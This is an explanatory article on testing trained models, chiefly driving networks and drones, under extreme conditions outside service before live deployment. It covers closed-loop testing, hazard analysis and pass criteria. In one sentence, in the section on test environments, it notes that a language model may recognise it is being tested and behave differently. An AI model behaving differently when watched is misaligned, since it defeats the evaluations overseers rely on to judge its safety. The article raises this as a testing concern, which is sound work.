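# Testing a trained model at its operating limits, outside service, before live deployment

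## What this stage of testing is and why it exists

Testing a trained model at its operating limits, outside service, means running it under harsh conditions in a non-operational environment, where no real user, customer or live process depends on its output. The model might steer a car on a closed track, fly a drone over a restricted range, control a pump on a test rig, or operate a computer account inside an isolated copy of a company's systems. Engineers do this after tests on recorded data and in simulation, and before live deployment, when the model's outputs start to affect real traffic, processes or users.

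The limits are the edges of the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work, such as speeds, loads, temperatures, weather and kinds of request. Road-vehicle engineers call this range the operational design domain. Extreme conditions lie at the edge of the range or just beyond it, and include fast changes and combinations of stresses that would each be harmless alone. Testers need an acceptance criterion, a measurable rule for whether a trial passes or fails, such as "the car stays within one metre of the lane centre". They set it before the trial because a rule written afterwards tends to fit whatever happened.

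### What a trained model is

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than from rules written by a person. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs match a collection of examples. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a small model, built at the chip maker NVIDIA, that uses about 250,000 parameters to turn a camera image into a steering command. The training procedure compared each proposed command with what a human driver had done at that moment, and changed the parameters to reduce the squared difference. The team had collected about 72 hours of driving, and wrote no rules about lane markings.

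The code of such a network is short and readable, but it only describes how to multiply and add, and it is the same whether the network steers well or badly. How well the network steers depends on its parameters, which mean little individually. Bojarski and colleagues could not even cleanly separate the parts that detect road features from the parts that steer. An engineer cannot read the code or parameters to find out what the network will do on a wet, unmarked road with the sun low ahead, so she has to run it on that road or something like it.

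High accuracy on familiar examples does not show that a model will work on unfamiliar ones. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an image classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

### Static analysis and dynamic testing

Engineers can check a model through static analysis, which means inspecting its code, weights or documents without running it, or through dynamic testing, which means running it and observing what it does. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance for engineers who must argue that a learned component is safe, accepts either kind of evidence and requires test data to be separate from training data.

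The most ambitious form of static analysis is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the output stays within stated bounds for every input in a defined set. Where a proof exists, it is better than any number of trials because it covers inputs that nobody tried. According to the National Academies, however, researchers benchmark these methods on small image collections, orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and cannot feasibly extend them to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models (the large general-purpose models that include language models). The provable properties are also narrow. A proof might cover every image whose pixels differ from a given one by less than a fixed amount, but not the changes caused by fog or a shift in the weather. It may be possible to verify a small controller with a handful of inputs, though existing methods fail even on some small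 networks. For everything larger, in the words of the National Academies, "verification is forced to rely on testing".

### Stored data and the closed loop

In the cheapest dynamic test, called offline or open-loop testing, the tester feeds the model recorded inputs and compares its outputs with known right answers. The outputs don't affect later inputs. If the model is a network that steers a car, for example, frame 101 is the one the camera recorded while a human drove, whatever steering command the network gives for frame 100. In a closed loop, the model's outputs change the inputs it receives next. If the network steers slightly left, the next image shows the road from slightly further left.

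In an invented example, a network steers a car at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres a second, and its output leaves the car pointing one degree too far to the right. All its training images come from near the lane centre. On a recording of a human driving, the network's error stays at one degree from the first frame to the last, because the driver kept the camera in the middle of the lane. A tester who allows errors of up to two degrees passes the network.

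When the network drives, a one-degree error at that speed carries the car 15 centimetres sideways in the first second. The camera view then differs slightly from anything in the training data, so the error grows. Suppose it grows by two degrees for every metre off centre. During the next second the error is about 1.3 degrees, and the car ends up 33 centimetres out. Although each error is not much larger than the one before, the car is 89 centimetres out after four seconds and 1.8 metres out after six, with about half of it in the next lane.

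*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general argument. Suppose a model trained on an expert's demonstrations errs with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations the expert gets into. A naive count gives Tε mistakes over T steps. But if the first mistake takes the model somewhere unfamiliar, where every later output is wrong too, the expected total is roughly T²ε/2. The paper gives an upper bound of T²ε and cites problems in which the total does grow with the square of T. The NVIDIA network produced 30 outputs a second, or 1,800 steps a minute. With an error rate of one in a million, the naive count is 0.0018 mistakes in one minute and the upper bound is 3.2.

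That bound is a worst case, not a forecast. Ross and colleagues also show that the total grows only in proportion to T if a competent driver could recover from any single mistake within a few steps. In that result, however, ε is the error rate in the situations the model itself gets into, which only a closed-loop run can measure. For continuous outputs such as steering angles, the worst case is more severe. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a problem in which a small error grows exponentially with the number of steps, up to a ceiling.

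Builders of driving networks ran into this problem early. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) recounts how Dean Pomerleau, who built the ALVINN driving network in 1989, added to his training data artificial images that showed the road as if the car had drifted, each paired with a command to steer back. Bojarski and colleagues did much the same with two extra cameras, and warned that without such examples the car slowly drifts off the road. Ross and colleagues proposed a more general method called DAgger, in which the model drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the model is trained again with those answers added to the data. These methods widen the range of situations from which a model can recover, but they don't show where that range ends.

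The two kinds of test often disagree. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three publicly available steering networks in 90 scenarios in a commercial driving simulator, once on stored images and once with the network driving. A network passed on stored images if its steering error averaged less than 2.5 degrees, and passed when driving if it kept the car within about a metre of the lane centre. The two results differed in 45.5% to 63.3% of the scenarios, depending on the network. In one of these scenarios, the error stayed under one degree on every image, but the car still strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

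Almost all the disagreements were runs that passed on stored data but failed in the closed loop, where the network drove. Adding up Ul Haq and colleagues' results for the three networks gives 194 passes on stored data, of which 150 became failures in the closed loop. Of the 76 runs that failed on stored data, 74 also failed in the closed loop. A pass on stored data was therefore weak evidence that a network would drive well, since 77% of the runs that passed went on to fail, compared with 83% of all runs. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for road or weather conditions in which the stored-data test could replace the closed-loop test, but found no rule that predicted agreement with an accuracy above 71%. The three networks came from a 2016 public competition and drove poorly in the simulator, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The direction of the disagreement should still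 hold, because it follows from the way errors accumulate.

Newer stored-data scores predict closed-loop driving better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for driving planners on both kinds of test. The traditional score, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, had no detectable correlation with closed-loop scores across seven planners, and the planner with the smallest distance had the second-lowest closed-loop score. (The ranks in the paper's table give a correlation of −0.14, not the printed −0.36, but with seven planners neither differs detectably from zero.) A richer score, which counts collisions, departures from the road and progress along the route, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight planners. One very cautious planner still fell from third place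 on that score to fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalised it for driving too slowly.

The comparison covered only eight planners, and its closed-loop tests were run in a simulator. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that closed-loop results also depend on chance and on details of the controller and the simulator, which recorded data may not reflect. Scores on stored data are a reasonable way to choose which models should go on to a more expensive test, but they are weak grounds for letting a model drive.

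### The order of the stages

Development normally moves from tests in which a mistake does the least harm to those in which it does the most. Teams first test the model on stored data. They then run it in a closed loop with a simulated world, where a crash wastes only computer time. Some teams connect the real controller hardware to the simulated plant, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. Tests outside service follow, using a real machine or real software in a closed loop in a non-operational environment. Before limited live use, many teams run the model in shadow mode, in which it receives live inputs and the team records its outputs without using them. In limited live use, the model acts on a few real users, vehicles or processes under close watch, with someone able to take over. Full service removes the special restrictions, but monitoring continues.

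Regulators now expect something close to this series for driverless cars. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems are sound through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and must monitor performance after deployment.

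Some projects go straight from simulation to public roads. Bojarski and colleagues describe a simulator built from about 100 miles of recorded routes and then drives on public roads in New Jersey, where the network steered for about 98% of a typical trip, not counting lane changes and turns. That may be defensible for lane-keeping in ordinary conditions with a person ready to take the wheel, but it is a poor way to learn about extremes. On a public road, testers have to take the conditions that come, and they cannot responsibly provoke a skid near other people's cars. In a simulator they can provoke anything, but a simulated skid is only as accurate as the equations behind it, and the difference between simulated and real behaviour (the sim-to-real gap) may be widest in the harshest conditions. This stage exists mainly because a track or test rig lets testers create extreme conditions deliberately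 and observe the system's real physical behaviour.

### Non-operational, low-risk and realistic

People often use the phrase "a safe test environment" to cover three properties, though an environment can have one without the others. An environment is non-operational if nobody depends on the model's output, low-risk if a failure does little damage, and realistic if the model's inputs and the consequences of its outputs resemble those of service.

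| Arrangement | Non-operational | Low-risk | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored camera images | Yes | Yes | Real images, no consequences |
| Simulator | Yes | Yes | As far as its equations go |
| Quarter-size car in an alley | Yes | Yes | Real physics, wrong mass and speed |
| Full-size car at its grip limit on a closed track | Yes | No, if anyone is aboard | Largely |
| Public road with a driver ready to take over | No | Depends on the driver | Yes |
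| Live sorting of office mail that a clerk checks | No | Yes | Yes |

A surrogate platform is a machine that stands in for the final one because it is cheaper, safer or easier to stop. The small car is one example. An earlier one comes from the project that NVIDIA's grew out of, in which a radio-controlled car learned to drive through a junk-filled alley. Bojarski and colleagues put its average distance between crashes at about 20 metres in complex surroundings. Nobody would accept that crash rate from a full-size vehicle, even on private land.

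Confusing these properties can make a test unsafe or its results misleading. A team that assumes a non-operational test is low-risk may let people stand too close to a robot arm moving at full speed. If it assumes that a low-risk test is also realistic, it may put too much weight on a good result. Realism is harder to achieve with software agents because a language model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

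### Where the practice comes from, and what learning changes

Flight testers have worked this way for most of the history of aviation. They divide a programme into test points, each a manoeuvre under stated conditions, and begin on the ground. In the air they move from mild conditions to severe ones in steps, taking each step only if the result of the last one permits it. This procedure is called build-up. By the end they have shown that the aircraft is safe somewhat beyond the limits in its flight manual. Car makers do comparable work on proving grounds, and engineers commissioning a chemical plant often run water through the pipes before the feedstock.

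All of these people have a written specification to test against, and they can use physics to infer what happens between test points. If a wing behaves well at 200 knots and at 220, they have good reason to expect it to behave well at 210. Some effects in aircraft are abrupt, most notoriously flutter, but aerodynamic theory indicates where to look for them.

A learned component takes away much of both. According to the National Academies, its training examples serve as its functional specification, in place of a written one. Nobody can collect an example of every possible combination of inputs, so the specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples will produce a response between the two correct answers. Some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty meeting this assumption. A network may handle light and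 heavy rain but fail in moderate rain, or handle rain and dusk separately but fail in rain at dusk.

The weakness is likely to be worst at the edge of the operating envelope. Training methods usually minimise average error, which favours common cases over rare ones, and extreme conditions are rare in most datasets. The National Academies add that some assumptions behind a learned component, particularly about how it will detect novel situations, cannot be checked before deployment. Testers can respond by placing test points closer together and combining stresses. Many also add run-time assurance, an independent layer that overrides the model when it is about to break a safety limit, so that the system's safety does not depend on how the network behaves between test points.

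## Choosing the extreme conditions and the pass criteria

Nobody can test every combination of conditions near the edge of an operating envelope. Ten quantities with five settings each give almost ten million combinations, and a day on a track might allow fifty runs. A tester therefore needs a reason for choosing each condition, and the best reason is that it could cause a particular accident. She can start with the accident, identify the physical limit behind it, and then choose a condition to create on the track and a quantity to measure.

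### From a hazard to a test

Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, worked this way for the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Researchers study such manoeuvres because a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop may still be able to turn clear of it. For tyre grip, the derivation has five steps:

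1. The physical limit. A tyre's braking force and sideways force share one budget, the road's friction coefficient multiplied by the load on the tyre: √(Fx² + Fy²) ≤ μFz.
2. The way of breaking it. The car needs more sideways force than the budget allows, so the tyres slide.
3. The unsafe control action. The controller demands more steering than the available grip can deliver.
4. The condition that makes this likely. The road is slippery, for example because of rain.
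5. The quantity that reveals it. The tester records peak sideways acceleration, which should stop rising at about μ times gravity however hard the controller steers.

The formula also suggests which conditions to combine. A car braking at 4.7 m/s² on dry asphalt (μ = 0.9) can still corner at up to 7.5 m/s². In rain (μ = 0.6), the same braking leaves only 3.5 m/s² for cornering. The one-third drop in friction cuts the grip left for cornering by more than half, which separate tests of rain and braking would not show.

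Chandra Shekar and colleagues drew up four such chains:

| Limit | Way of breaking it | Unsafe control action | Condition to vary | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180° reversal | Car turns too little or too far | Next phase starts too early or too late | Switching thresholds, starting state | Heading change |
| Tyre grip | Tyres saturate | Steering demand exceeds grip | Weather and road friction | Peak sideways acceleration |
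| Spin rate | Yaw becomes unstable | Rotation grows beyond control | Reverse speed, steering | Peak yaw rate |
| Body roll | Car rolls too far | Load transfer cuts the stability margin | Reverse speed, friction | Peak roll angle |

The last two entries under "unsafe control action" describe what happens to the car, not what the controller does. An entry such as "holds full steering lock at too high a reverse speed" would be better, because a tester can look for that in a log. The table also covers only failures that a simple model of a car on a flat surface can represent, so it leaves out sensor errors, actuator faults and other road users.

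### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The order of these questions comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), safety engineer Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards (states of the system) that could lead to them. Second, they diagram the control structure, showing who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back. Third, they look for unsafe control actions. Fourth, they look for scenarios that would explain why each action might occur.

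A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when needed, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applied these categories to a simulated delivery drone that had learned by trial and error to fly through a forest. The losses it considered included injury to a person, and the hazards included coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. The unsafe actions were failing to avoid a tree, swerving when nothing was there, swerving too late and swerving too weakly.

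A trained network makes the control structure hard to draw. An ordinary autopilot might have separate modules for navigation and obstacle avoidance, with commands passing between them, but the drone's network turned sensor readings directly into actions. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead divided the mission by time, into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and looked for unsafe actions in the recorded flights. This makes the method usable on a network, but analysts can only find unsafe actions that occurred in those flights.

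STPA can find problems that other reviews miss. A Department of Defense guidebook describes how a team applied it to an uncrewed aircraft with a neural-network controller, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight test. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some of the issues concerned the handover between human and autopilot, including a transition manoeuvre that was supposed to be safe but might not have been. The case had no control group, so a second conventional review might also have found some of these issues. The guidebook warns that results depend heavily on the analysts' skill and that STPA gives no probabilities.

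Analysts can also start before there is a system to test. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would bring one aircraft into formation with another. The control structure in that analysis includes the network, the run-time assurance system, the ground station and the other aircraft's pilot. A handover between any of these may deserve its own test point.

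### ISO 21448 and failures without a fault

Traditional safety engineering for cars concentrates on hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, which the standard ISO 26262 covers. A driving network that mistakes a white lorry for the sky has not malfunctioned in this sense if its hardware and code worked as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers these cases and names machine learning as an area where they matter.

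The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition of signs, and the triggering condition is a sign of that kind in that position. The condition to vary in the J-turn table is also a triggering condition.

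Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain how the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. It aims to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Tests derived from a hazard mainly cover the known ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests among the recommended methods for the unknown ones. Extreme-condition testing cannot replace that driving, but searching for the boundary between success and failure can reveal scenarios nobody had thought of.

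ISO 21448 places the acceptance criteria for remaining risk in its chapter on hazards, several chapters before the ones on testing. It excludes cyberattacks and the faults covered by ISO 26262, so a team that follows it alone will not plan a test with a failed sensor. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

### Kinds of extreme condition

Hazard analysis usually leads to six kinds of extreme condition. The examples below are for a car, but each kind has a counterpart in other machines.

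| Kind | Example | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Edge value | Lowest road friction in the envelope | Too little margin |
| Combination | Low friction while braking in a bend | Stresses that draw on one budget |
| Rapid transient | Dry asphalt that turns to ice within a car's length | Late or excessive correction |
| Disturbed starting state | A start while the car is still rolling or bouncing | Dependence on a settled start |
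| Injected fault | Delayed camera images, a stuck steering motor | No working fallback |
| State just outside the envelope | Wind slightly above the stated maximum | Sudden failure without warning |

Rapid changes in conditions and starts from a disturbed state are easy to overlook because a list of operating limits normally gives steady values. A drone may fly well in still air and in a steady wind of 8 m/s, yet crash when it leaves the shelter of a building and the wind it meets rises from near zero to 8 m/s within half a second.

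Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately to see how the system responds. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose ranges for a learned controller: random noise on the sensors, loss of up to half the field of view, sensor delays of up to five frames, and actuator lags of up to five time steps. The NVIDIA steering network produced 30 outputs a second, so with a five-frame delay the car would steer by an image captured 1.4 metres back at 30 km/h and 5.6 metres back at 120 km/h. The tester should therefore combine the longest delay with the highest speed.

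How a sensor fails matters because some failures are harder to detect than others. Software can easily detect a camera that stops sending images. If the camera keeps sending its last good image, messages still arrive on time and each looks normal, so the car may drive straight on when the road curves. For a stuck actuator, timing also matters. If the steering motor sticks on a straight road, there is time to brake, but if it sticks halfway through a lane change, the car is left heading out of its lane. Testers should inject each fault at several points in a manoeuvre, including the worst point they can identify.

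Conditions just outside the operating envelope need a different pass criterion. The drone's makers never promised that it would deliver parcels in a gale, so failing to deliver one is not a defect. The drone passes if it recognises the problem and lands instead of crashing.

### How severe a fair test can be

A test so severe that any controller would fail it reveals little about the controller being tested. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, require every test to begin in a state from which at least one safe course of action exists. They calculate these states from how quickly the vehicles can brake and accelerate.

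Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and its controller needs half a second to react. The car covers 10 metres before braking starts and, with a friction coefficient of 0.9, another 23 metres before it stops. An obstacle that appears 38 metres ahead is a demanding but fair test, because the car can stop with 5 metres to spare. In rain, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the car needs 44 metres to stop, so it cannot pass the same test by braking alone. If a tester ran both tests and reported a 50% pass rate, that figure would be a result of the distance she chose. She could still use the wet run with a different criterion, such as a maximum impact speed.

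Checking that the starting state is within every limit isn't enough. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aircraft at the minimum permitted separation may be closing so fast that no control input can stop it from breaking the limit a moment later.

Li and colleagues tested four open-source autopilots in simulation, placing vehicles at these critical distances and speeds, and found accidents, traffic violations and software failures. Many of the failures appeared only at precise positions and speeds that random simulation would rarely hit. The method assumes that an autopilot that passes the most critical case will pass easier ones. This assumption is safer for a controller with consistent rules than for a learned one, so a few easier cases are still worth testing.

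### Boundary search and failure-path testing

When a tester doesn't know where performance starts to break down, she can use earlier results to choose the next test. The Department of Defense describes two automated techniques for this. An outlier search runs many simulated trials and uses statistics to pick out unusual results, such as those several standard deviations from the mean. A boundary search looks for regions where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. Both help testers decide what to test in their limited time on real machines, but only if the simulation represents the real system well enough.

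In the drone tests, Senczyszyn and colleagues recorded success rates of 100% in still air and at 2.25 m/s, 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. They recommended limiting operation to winds of up to 4.5 m/s. The success rate drops sharply somewhere between 4.5 and 9 m/s, but the data don't show where. A boundary search could locate the drop more precisely by testing 6.75 m/s next and then repeatedly halving whichever interval contained it. Four steps would narrow the interval to about 0.3 m/s, whereas evenly spaced tests would need about fifteen new wind speeds for the same precision. Each step needs repeated flights because results vary from flight to flight, and the search can miss a second region of failure between two wind speeds that both passed.

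Failure-path testing starts from a sequence of events that could end badly. For example, a network connection drops, the software reuses old data, the controller acts on it and the machine enters a forbidden area. The tester triggers the first event and checks the response at each stage. The Department of Defense lists triggers such as invalid inputs, slow networks, exhausted memory and two processes using the same data at once. For each, the tester checks whether the system logs the error, retries or switches to a fallback, and loses functions gradually rather than all at once. Once a path has caused a failure, the team should add it to a set of automated tests that it repeats after every software change.

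Failure-path testing suits software agents as well as machines, because many agent failures begin with an ordinary error from another program. Its main weakness is that nobody can list every failure path in a complex system. A test can also miss a fault whose effects appear only after the run ends, so testers should keep recording for a while after the system seems to have recovered.

### Writing the pass criteria

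Training optimizes a model to score well on its objective, so a high score on the same measure is weak evidence that the model is safe. A test that reuses the objective will also miss anything important that the objective omits. At least part of the acceptance criterion should therefore come from the hazard analysis.

In the drone study, a 100% success rate hid a hazard. The drone completed all 20 flights in still air with a single tree in the way. It did not hit the tree, but it came closer than the permitted 0.25 metres, which the study defines as a hazard. Requiring the drone to reach the target and never come within 0.25 metres of an obstacle would have revealed the problem before wind was added. The recommended limit of 4.5 m/s is based on the more lenient success rate, and even by that measure the drone failed in 5% of flights.

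An average error can also hide rare, severe failures. A disturbance that pushes a car slightly off its path on every run can produce the same average error as one that leaves most runs unaffected but sends the car across the road in a few. *When and How Severely* (2026), a paper on sensor noise in driving models, proposes combining a noise limit for each scenario with a cap on the rate of severe failures. A single noise limit for all driving was stricter than necessary in four of the paper's six scenarios. Separate limits are more useful, provided the vehicle can reliably identify which scenario it is in.

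A pass criterion also needs a time window. "The car ends up facing the other way" could be met by a controlled turn or by a car that spun, slid and happened to stop at the right angle. For each quantity, the tester should write down when measurement starts and stops, and which events in the test equipment could be mistaken for a failure.

### The J-turn study as a test design

Chandra Shekar and colleagues applied most of these ideas in one simulated test campaign. The controller came from the method in *ManeuverGPT* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025), in which software agents built on a language model write a schedule of driving commands, run it in the CARLA driving simulator and revise it based on the result. The schedule has five phases: reverse, steer, counter-steer, accelerate and brake. Each phase has a fixed command, and thresholds determine when the next phase starts. The two most important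 thresholds are the reverse speed at which steering begins and the heading change at which counter-steering begins.

The agents tried to minimise an objective that combined the final heading error, a collision penalty, and jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration). Azdam and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the car turned to within 10 degrees of a full reversal. They reported a success rate of 90.11% for a sedan and 70.57% for a sports coupe. They repeated the trials from identical starting states, so even the higher rate is weak evidence of performance under other conditions.

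Chandra Shekar and colleagues then varied six things:

| Dimension | Settings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, fog, rain (μ = 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.6) | Change the available grip |
| Wait before the manoeuvre | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s | Disturb the starting state |
| Reverse speed at which steering begins | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s | Shift the schedule |
| Heading change at which counter-steering begins | 75°, 90°, 105° | Shift the schedule |
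| Time of day | Day, night | Check the test set-up |
| Recording time after the manoeuvre | 0, 5, 10 s | Check the test set-up |

The settings combine to give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 trials. The last two dimensions should make no difference, because the controller doesn't use a camera and the extra recording begins after the controller has finished. If either had changed the results, it would have revealed a problem with the set-up. Acceptance was 16.8% by day and 17.0% at night, and it varied almost as little across the recording times.

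A trial had to meet two criteria. For completion, the car had to turn between 170 and 190 degrees while the controller was active, the tolerance that Azdam and colleagues had used. For recoverability, the car had to be settled when the controller handed back control, which the training cost function did not require. A car counted as settled if, throughout the last half second, its yaw rate stayed within 20 degrees a second and its sideslip (the angle between its heading and its direction of travel) stayed within 15 degrees.

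The car met the completion criterion in 215 trials (18.7%) and both criteria in 195 (16.9%). It turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned by less than 30 degrees, and too far in 271. The acceptance rate was slightly higher in rain (22.6%) than on dry roads (20.1%), although rain would be the worst weather according to the tyre-grip chain. The chain had identified a plausible danger, but it was not the main one for this controller.

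The two switching thresholds mattered more, and they interacted. When steering began at 10 m/s, 37.5% to 56.2% of trials passed, and a later counter-steer raised the pass rate. When steering began at 6 m/s, 43.8% passed with the earliest counter-steer and none passed with the later ones. Varying one threshold at a time would have led to opposite conclusions about counter-steering, depending on the speed at which steering was set to begin.

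### How a looser score reversed the ranking

The test software's built-in score passed any run that had no collision flag and a heading change within 25 degrees of a full reversal, measured over the whole run, including the time after the controller had finished. By that score, the best combination was steering at 18 m/s and counter-steering at 105 degrees, with 54.2% success. Under the stricter criteria, none of the 96 trials with that combination passed, and the car typically turned 158 degrees under control and coasted through the rest of the turn.

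The built-in score was looser about heading but passed fewer trials overall, 156 against 195. Only 80 trials passed on both measures. Of the 115 trials that only the built-in score rejected, 73 had collision flags caused by resetting the simulated scene, and the other 42 drifted after the controller had handed back control. Two teams comparing only overall pass rates, 13.5% and 16.9%, might have thought their scores roughly agreed, but the team using the built-in score would have picked a combination of settings that never worked.

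### What the 16.9% measures

Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute almost all of the fall from 90.11% to 16.9% to the change in test conditions. The comparison is less direct than it looks because the testers changed the switching thresholds, which are part of the controller's own schedule and which the learning method is meant to choose. Trials with other thresholds don't test the controller as trained. They are a good way to measure how precisely the thresholds must be set, but they shouldn't be counted in the same percentage as trials in rain.

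The shortest wait was half a second after the simulator placed the car in the scene. All 288 trials that used it failed, whatever the weather, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. A disturbed start is a legitimate extreme condition, but real cars don't drop into place just before an evasive manoeuvre. Without those trials, acceptance rises to 195 of 864, or 22.6%. The 4.9% acceptance rate in fog is also hard to interpret because the car was already rolling at 0.49 m/s when those trials began.

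A better comparison would keep the trained thresholds and vary only the weather and the starting state. If the trained thresholds are among the combinations tested, the best combination's result is an upper limit on how well the trained controller could have done in these trials. That combination passed 54 of 96 trials, or 54 of 72 (75%) when trials with the shortest wait are excluded. The trained controller could have done much worse. The results support the claim that the 90.11% figure does not carry over to other conditions, but the 16.9% figure does not measure the trained controller's performance.

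The evidence is also weaker than the number of trials suggests. Time of day and recording time had almost no effect, so the grid effectively contains 192 distinct conditions, each run six times. Clear and cloudy weather have the same friction and gave the same acceptance rate, so there may be only 144 physically different conditions.

### The adaptive search

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also asked whether a boundary search could have found the same pattern with fewer trials. They replayed a search on the stored results, revealing each outcome only when the search selected that point. It began at the corners of the grid, with every combination of lowest and highest settings in each kind of weather, which took 128 trials. Wherever two tested points along one dimension had different outcomes, it tested the point halfway between them, which took 60 more trials. It then tried 32 points in the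 interior, in case the corner tests had missed something. Finally, it tested the neighbours of every accepted point until each accepted region was surrounded by rejected or already tested points. This last step took 411 trials.

The search stopped after 631 trials, which covered 55% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted points. The 14 it missed lay in two small regions, where steering began at 14 or 18 m/s and counter-steering began at 75 degrees. The search had tried 68 points there, and all of them failed. Missing these safe settings reduces performance, but missing an equally small region of failure would leave a hazard in place.

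A common measure of coverage, the share of each dimension's settings that appear in at least one trial, stayed at 100% throughout this loss. The share of the boundary found was more informative, at 92.8%, but the researchers could calculate it only because they already had the complete results. A team using the search in practice would not have those results, so it would not know what it had missed.

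The search also saved less than it appears to have. Running each of the 192 distinct conditions once would have covered every combination and taken less than a third of the 631 trials. A small pilot test of the two dimensions that should make no difference would have justified dropping them first. Adaptive search is more useful when every dimension matters and each trial is expensive, as it is with a real car.

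The campaign also shows why testers must check that their measurements are accurate. Accepted trials had an average peak sideways acceleration of 17.0 m/s², but tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.9 can provide only about 8.8 m/s², and two later runs on a real car gave much lower readings. The simulator's acceleration signal therefore could not be used to test whether the tyres were saturated. Heading change agreed much better with the real car, so the completion criterion was more reliable.

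## Choosing where to test

A simulator with unreliable acceleration readings, like the one in the J-turn study, cannot show whether a controller demands too much of the tyres. Testing that requires real tyres, but it may not require real traffic or even a full-size car. For each available environment, a tester can check which parts are real and which are modelled. The part that causes the hazard should be real, because a modelled part fails only in the ways that somebody wrote into the model. Parts that are dangerous, expensive or slow to set up can often be modelled.

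The Department of Defense calls testing with such mixtures live-virtual-constructive testing. "Live" refers to actual systems in real surroundings, "virtual" to simulated systems that often have a person at the controls, and "constructive" to systems that exist only as models in a synthetic world. A real drone might fly beside a simulated aircraft that a pilot controls, while software adds fifty more aircraft to the drone's radar picture. The guidebook recommends starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures, and it warns that joining the three is technically complex.

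| Environment | Real | Modelled or missing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop bench | Controller hardware and its timing | The machine and its surroundings | A model that runs in real time |
| Full-system ground rig | Computers, wiring, hydraulics, actuators | Airflow and flight | A nearly complete set of aircraft systems |
| Surrogate or scaled platform | Motion, sensors, weather | The final machine's size, mass and speed | Showing which results carry over |
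| Closed track or range | Whole machine, ground, weather | Spontaneous behaviour of other people | Staff and site time for every run |
| Track with simulated traffic | Machine and ground | Other road users | Keeping the two worlds in step |
| Non-production plant | Equipment and process | Full scale, neighbouring units, years of wear | A second plant |
| Phantom or animal tissue | Robot, instruments, contact | Some or all reactions of a living body | Specimens and surgeons' time |
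| Shadow mode | All inputs | Any effect of the outputs | Waiting for extremes to occur |

### Benches and ground rigs

On a hardware-in-the-loop bench, the controller's own computer runs the trained model but is wired to a second computer that simulates the machine. The second computer calculates what the sensors would report and sends the matching electrical signals. The controller sends back commands, and the simulation moves forward in real time. If a command comes late, the simulated machine carries on without it, as a real one would. An ordinary simulator can hide this failure by pausing until the controller has finished.

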